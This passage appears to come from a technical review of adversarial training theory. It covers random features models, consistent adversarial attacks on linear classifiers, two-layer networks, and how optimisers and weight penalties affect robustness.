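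*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies where universality fails, using a heuristic extension of Gordon's theorem to non-Gaussian inputs. It finds that the score of a new input behaves like the sum of a Gaussian part and a part that can keep the non-Gaussian shape of the inputs. In its test, matching Gaussian data correctly predicted performance for the squared loss but not for the other losses. The exception for the squared loss probably does not extend to adversarial training, because the adversarial loss also contains the average absolute residual, which depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its variance.

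Test error is also more sensitive than training error to small changes in the data. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) points out that if the loss is nearly flat in some direction, such a change can move the trained weights far while barely changing the training error. An ℓ2 penalty curves the loss upwards in every direction, but an ℓ1 penalty does not, so universality may be harder to prove for ℓ1.

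### Random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived exact errors for a simple nonlinear model. The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper in 2024. The model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and stays fixed:

f(x) = θ₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + θ_N σ(⟨w_N, x⟩).

The w's are random vectors of length 1, and training changes only the θ's. The function σ(t) is max(t, 0) minus a constant that makes its average zero. Each label is the output of a linear teacher β of length 1 plus noise of variance τ². The attack has an ℓ2 budget of ε. The number of random features N, the number of training points n and the input dimension d all grow in proportion.

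In this model, the number of parameters can differ from the input dimension, while in a linear model the two are equal. Without an attack, more features help because they can represent the teacher better. According to the paper's formulas, a model with unlimited data fails to explain 45% of the teacher's variance when N = d, 14% when N = 3d and 4% when N = 10d.

Each unit responds linearly to small changes while ⟨w, x⟩ is positive and not at all while it is negative. A small attack switches few units on or off, so it raises the absolute error by about ε times the length of the gradient, which is the sum of θw over the active units. This length varies with x, but Hassani and Javanmard proved that for almost all training points it is close to a single value, ‖Jθ‖₂, where J is a matrix that depends only on the first layer. Each unit is active for about half of all inputs. If the θ's roughly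 cancel in total, this gives

‖Jθ‖₂² ≈ ¼‖θ₁w₁ + … + θ_N w_N‖₂² + ¼‖θ‖₂².

So ‖Jθ‖₂ plays the same role in this network as the dual norm does in a linear model, but it is not an ℓp norm of the trained weights, and a different first layer would give a different norm.

The limiting adversarial risk also has the same form as in linear regression. If S is the standard risk, it equals

S(1 + κ² + 2√(2/π) κ), where κ = ε‖Jθ‖₂/√S.

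A min-max problem over five scalars determines both S and κ. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, gradient descent closely matched the theory.

Without an attack, the risk peaks at N = n and is lowest when N is much larger than n. With n = 3d, noiseless labels and attack budgets up to 0.5, the risk is instead lowest at a finite ratio N/n above 1, and adding more features increases it. For budgets of 1 or more, the risk rises with N, peaks at some N above n, and then falls, but never below 1 + τ², the risk of always predicting zero.

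Hassani and Javanmard trained without a lasting explicit penalty, so these results do not show that large models are bound to lose robustness. A strong enough penalty would shrink θ to zero and bring the risk down to 1 + τ², so a well-tuned penalty would remove at least some of the harm.

The definition of adversarial risk also matters, because the risk is measured against the original label even when an attack changes the true output for the input. Under this definition, the teacher has an adversarial risk of about τ² + ε² + 1.6ετ. Once ε reaches 1, learning the teacher perfectly would therefore be no better than predicting zero, which has a risk of 1 + τ².

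### Consistent attacks

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro address this problem for classification in *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* (ICML 2026). They call an attack consistent if it flips the model's prediction and leaves the teacher's score unchanged. For a linear teacher w⋆, the perturbation δ must satisfy ⟨w⋆, δ⟩ = 0.

We can derive when such an attack exists. Since δ is at right angles to the teacher, subtracting any multiple of w⋆ from the learned weights w makes no difference to the attack's effect:

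⟨w, δ⟩ = ⟨w − μw⋆, δ⟩ ≤ ε‖w − μw⋆‖* for every number μ.

Let D be the smallest value of ‖w − μw⋆‖* over all μ. No consistent attack can shift the score by more than εD, and by convex duality some consistent attack reaches this limit. A consistent attack on x therefore exists if and only if

|⟨w, x⟩| ≤ εD,

leaving aside inputs exactly at the limit.

For example, let the teacher be (1, 1), the learned weights (3, 1) and the input (0.5, −0.2). The teacher's score is 0.3 and the model's is 1.3. An unrestricted ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.4 moves the input to (0.1, −0.6), which lowers the model's score to −0.3. The prediction flips, but the teacher's score is now −0.5, so the new prediction is correct. The best consistent attack moves the input to (0.1, 0.2), which lowers the model's score only to 0.5. Here D is 2, while the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 4.

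If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the score ⟨w, x⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). The probability that a consistent attack exists is then

2Φ(εD/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

In the example, with independent standard Gaussian features, this probability is 20%. It rises to 39% for unrestricted attacks, where the full dual norm replaces D.

The definition of D allows μ = 0, so D is at most ‖w‖*. A penalty on the dual norm therefore limits vulnerability to consistent attacks, and Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro recommend it for this reason. But the penalty controls only an upper bound on D, and it also shrinks the part of w that points along the teacher, which the classifier needs for accuracy and a consistent attack cannot exploit. Their analysis of training uses only an ℓ2 penalty, so it does not test the recommendation.

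### What the usual robust error counts

For noiseless labels, the consistent robust error equals the usual robust error at a smaller budget, ε multiplied by D/‖w‖*. Under an ℓ2 attack, this factor is the sine of the angle between the learned weights and the teacher. The error formulas give these values for standard Gaussian inputs and a budget of 0.5:

| Cosine with the teacher | Clean error | Usual robust error | Consistent robust error |
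|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 54.6% | 51.7% |
| 0.8 | 20.5% | 44.4% | 34.1% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 38.9% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 38.3% | 0.0% |

Improving the cosine from 0.8 to 1 removes all the error under the consistent measure, but lowers it by only 6 points under the usual measure, because most of the remaining errors come from attacks that change the true label.

The consistent measure excludes attacks that change the teacher's score without changing its sign, even though these attacks preserve the label. The error from all label-preserving attacks therefore lies between the two columns.

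The choice of error measure affects the comparison of norms. Two of the classifiers compared earlier had the same clean error, but under an ℓ∞ attack the one with Gaussian weights had a boundary error of 6.9% and the sparser one 3.4%. Counting only consistent attacks, these errors fall to 4.0% and 3.3%. Much of the ℓ1 norm of the Gaussian weights comes from their copy of the teacher, and a consistent attack cannot use that part.

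The usual robust error therefore overstates the benefit of sparse weights in this case. More of the benefit should remain when data are very scarce, because the learned weights then overlap so little with the teacher that D is close to ‖w‖*. However, ℓ1 classifiers barely improve on guessing with so little data.

### The latent-variable model

The same ICML paper also studies a model in which a linear teacher determines the label from a hidden Gaussian vector z with d entries. The learner fits weights θ to p observed features, x = Fz + u, where F is a fixed matrix and u is noise. The attacker perturbs z, so for a consistent attack the relevant quantity is the dual-norm distance from Fᵀθ to the line through the teacher, rather than the norm of θ.

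In the main version, when p is at least d, the first d features are noisy copies of the hidden variables and the other p − d are pure noise. The noise in each feature has variance 1/p, and each hidden variable has variance 1/d, so adding features makes the informative ones less noisy. An attack on z cannot change the pure-noise features.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro tuned both the training budget and the strength of an ℓ2 penalty. Over the range of p/n they plotted, more features slightly increased the usual robust error and the consistent boundary error, but reduced the consistent robust error. The consistent robust error includes clean mistakes, which became less frequent. All three errors fell with more training data.

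A two-layer network with 256 hidden units, trained without attacks on the same kind of data, showed the same trends. In experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

The paper also concludes that both consistent trends reverse as p/n goes to infinity. This needs checking because it depends on the learned score losing all correlation with the teacher in that limit. Some correlation should remain, since the informative features become noiseless and the pure-noise features act mainly like an additional ridge penalty. The printed equations for p below and above d also don't match at p = d, although both describe the same model there.

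### Training two-layer networks

Training both layers is harder to analyse. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) studies a two-stage method for using unlabelled data. The first stage trains a model on labelled data without attacks, which then labels the unlabelled inputs. The second stage trains adversarially on those inputs, which far outnumber the input dimension. Xing found that two-layer networks trained this way predict about as well as a linear model with a particular ℓ2 penalty, which differs between the two stages. The analysis covers attacks of moderate strength, whereas most earlier theory for such networks assumed that attack strength shrinks to zero.

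The linear version suggests where the ℓ2 penalty comes from. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) uses penalised linear regression in the first stage and no penalty in the second. A result of Javanmard and colleagues implies that, with unlimited generated data, independent Gaussian features and an ℓ2 attack, the best second-stage weights are the first-stage weights scaled down, which is also the effect a ridge penalty would have here. Any error in the direction of the weights comes from the first stage, so a penalty suited to the teacher would help there. The paper reports that the two-stage method outperformed adversarial training on the labelled data alone when the input dimension was much larger than the number of labelled points.

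Other results for two-layer networks guarantee low error without identifying a norm to penalise. Wang, Zhang and Arora proved that, given an assumption about the data distribution, networks that interpolate under adversarial training can generalise well under moderate ℓ2 attacks. Interpolation therefore does not always cause robust overfitting. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* makes no assumption about the data distribution and also covers networks whose hidden layer changes substantially during training.

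### Optimisers and penalties in deep networks

Recent experiments on deep networks have varied the optimiser more than the penalty. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares Muon with stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. Muon limits the spectral norm of every update to a weight matrix. The paper reports that this helps prevent the unstable growth in spectral norms that often occurs with AdamW, but that Muon does not always give smaller spectral norms than stochastic gradient descent.

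The comparison therefore concerns the size and shape of the updates. Even if each update has a spectral norm of at most η, T updates can raise a layer's spectral norm by up to ηT. A difference in robustness between Muon and AdamW would not show that the spectral norm of the weights caused it, because the optimisers also follow different paths and may fit the training data to different degrees.

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied logistic regression on robustly separable data under ℓ∞ attacks. They proved that gradient descent with any constant step size leads to the classifier with the largest robust margin relative to the ℓ2 norm, whereas the earlier proof by Li and colleagues required very small steps. The bias of gradient descent towards ℓ2 therefore holds for large steps too, at least in linear models.

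For neural networks, Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with the attacked inputs held fixed. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2/η. In adversarial training, it rose and then oscillated with a downward trend, ending well below 2/η. This pattern held across several architectures, datasets and ways of computing attacks. Sharpness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, so these experiments do not show which norm of the weights stays small.

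Unlike Rice and colleagues in 2020, neither study compares weight penalties in different norms with the optimiser held fixed. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, ℓ1 did slightly better than ℓ2, which agrees with the linear theory for ℓ∞ attacks, but early stopping did better than either. The 2024 experiments with sign descent showed that the ranking of optimisers can change from one network to another. Vilucchio and colleagues argue that architecture, optimiser and stopping time matter more in adversarial training because they all implicitly regularise the model. The linear results support paying attention to these choices, but they do not show which is best for a deep network.

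A dual norm is hard to find for deep networks because the gradient of the output f with respect to the input, ∇f(x), depends on the input and on all the layers together. A small attack changes f by at most about ε‖∇f(x)‖*. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector w at every input, so a norm of the weights measures the attack's effect. In the random features model, the gradient's length is nearly the same for almost all inputs, but the proof relies on a first layer that is random and fixed.

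Ordinary norms of the weights can also change when the function does not. A network with one hidden unit that computes u max(vx, 0) gives the same output for every input whether its weights are u = 1, v = 1 or u = 0.1, v = 10, so it is equally vulnerable to attack in both cases. But the sum of squared weights is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, and the ℓ1 norm is 2 in the first and 10.1 in the second.

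The product of the layers' spectral norms avoids this problem and bounds how far an ℓ2 attack can move the output of a ReLU network, but the bound can be far too high. If the first layer stretches one direction by 10 and another by 1, and the second layer uses only the direction stretched by 1, the product is 10 times the real effect. Reducing the product could then shrink weights that an attacker cannot exploit.
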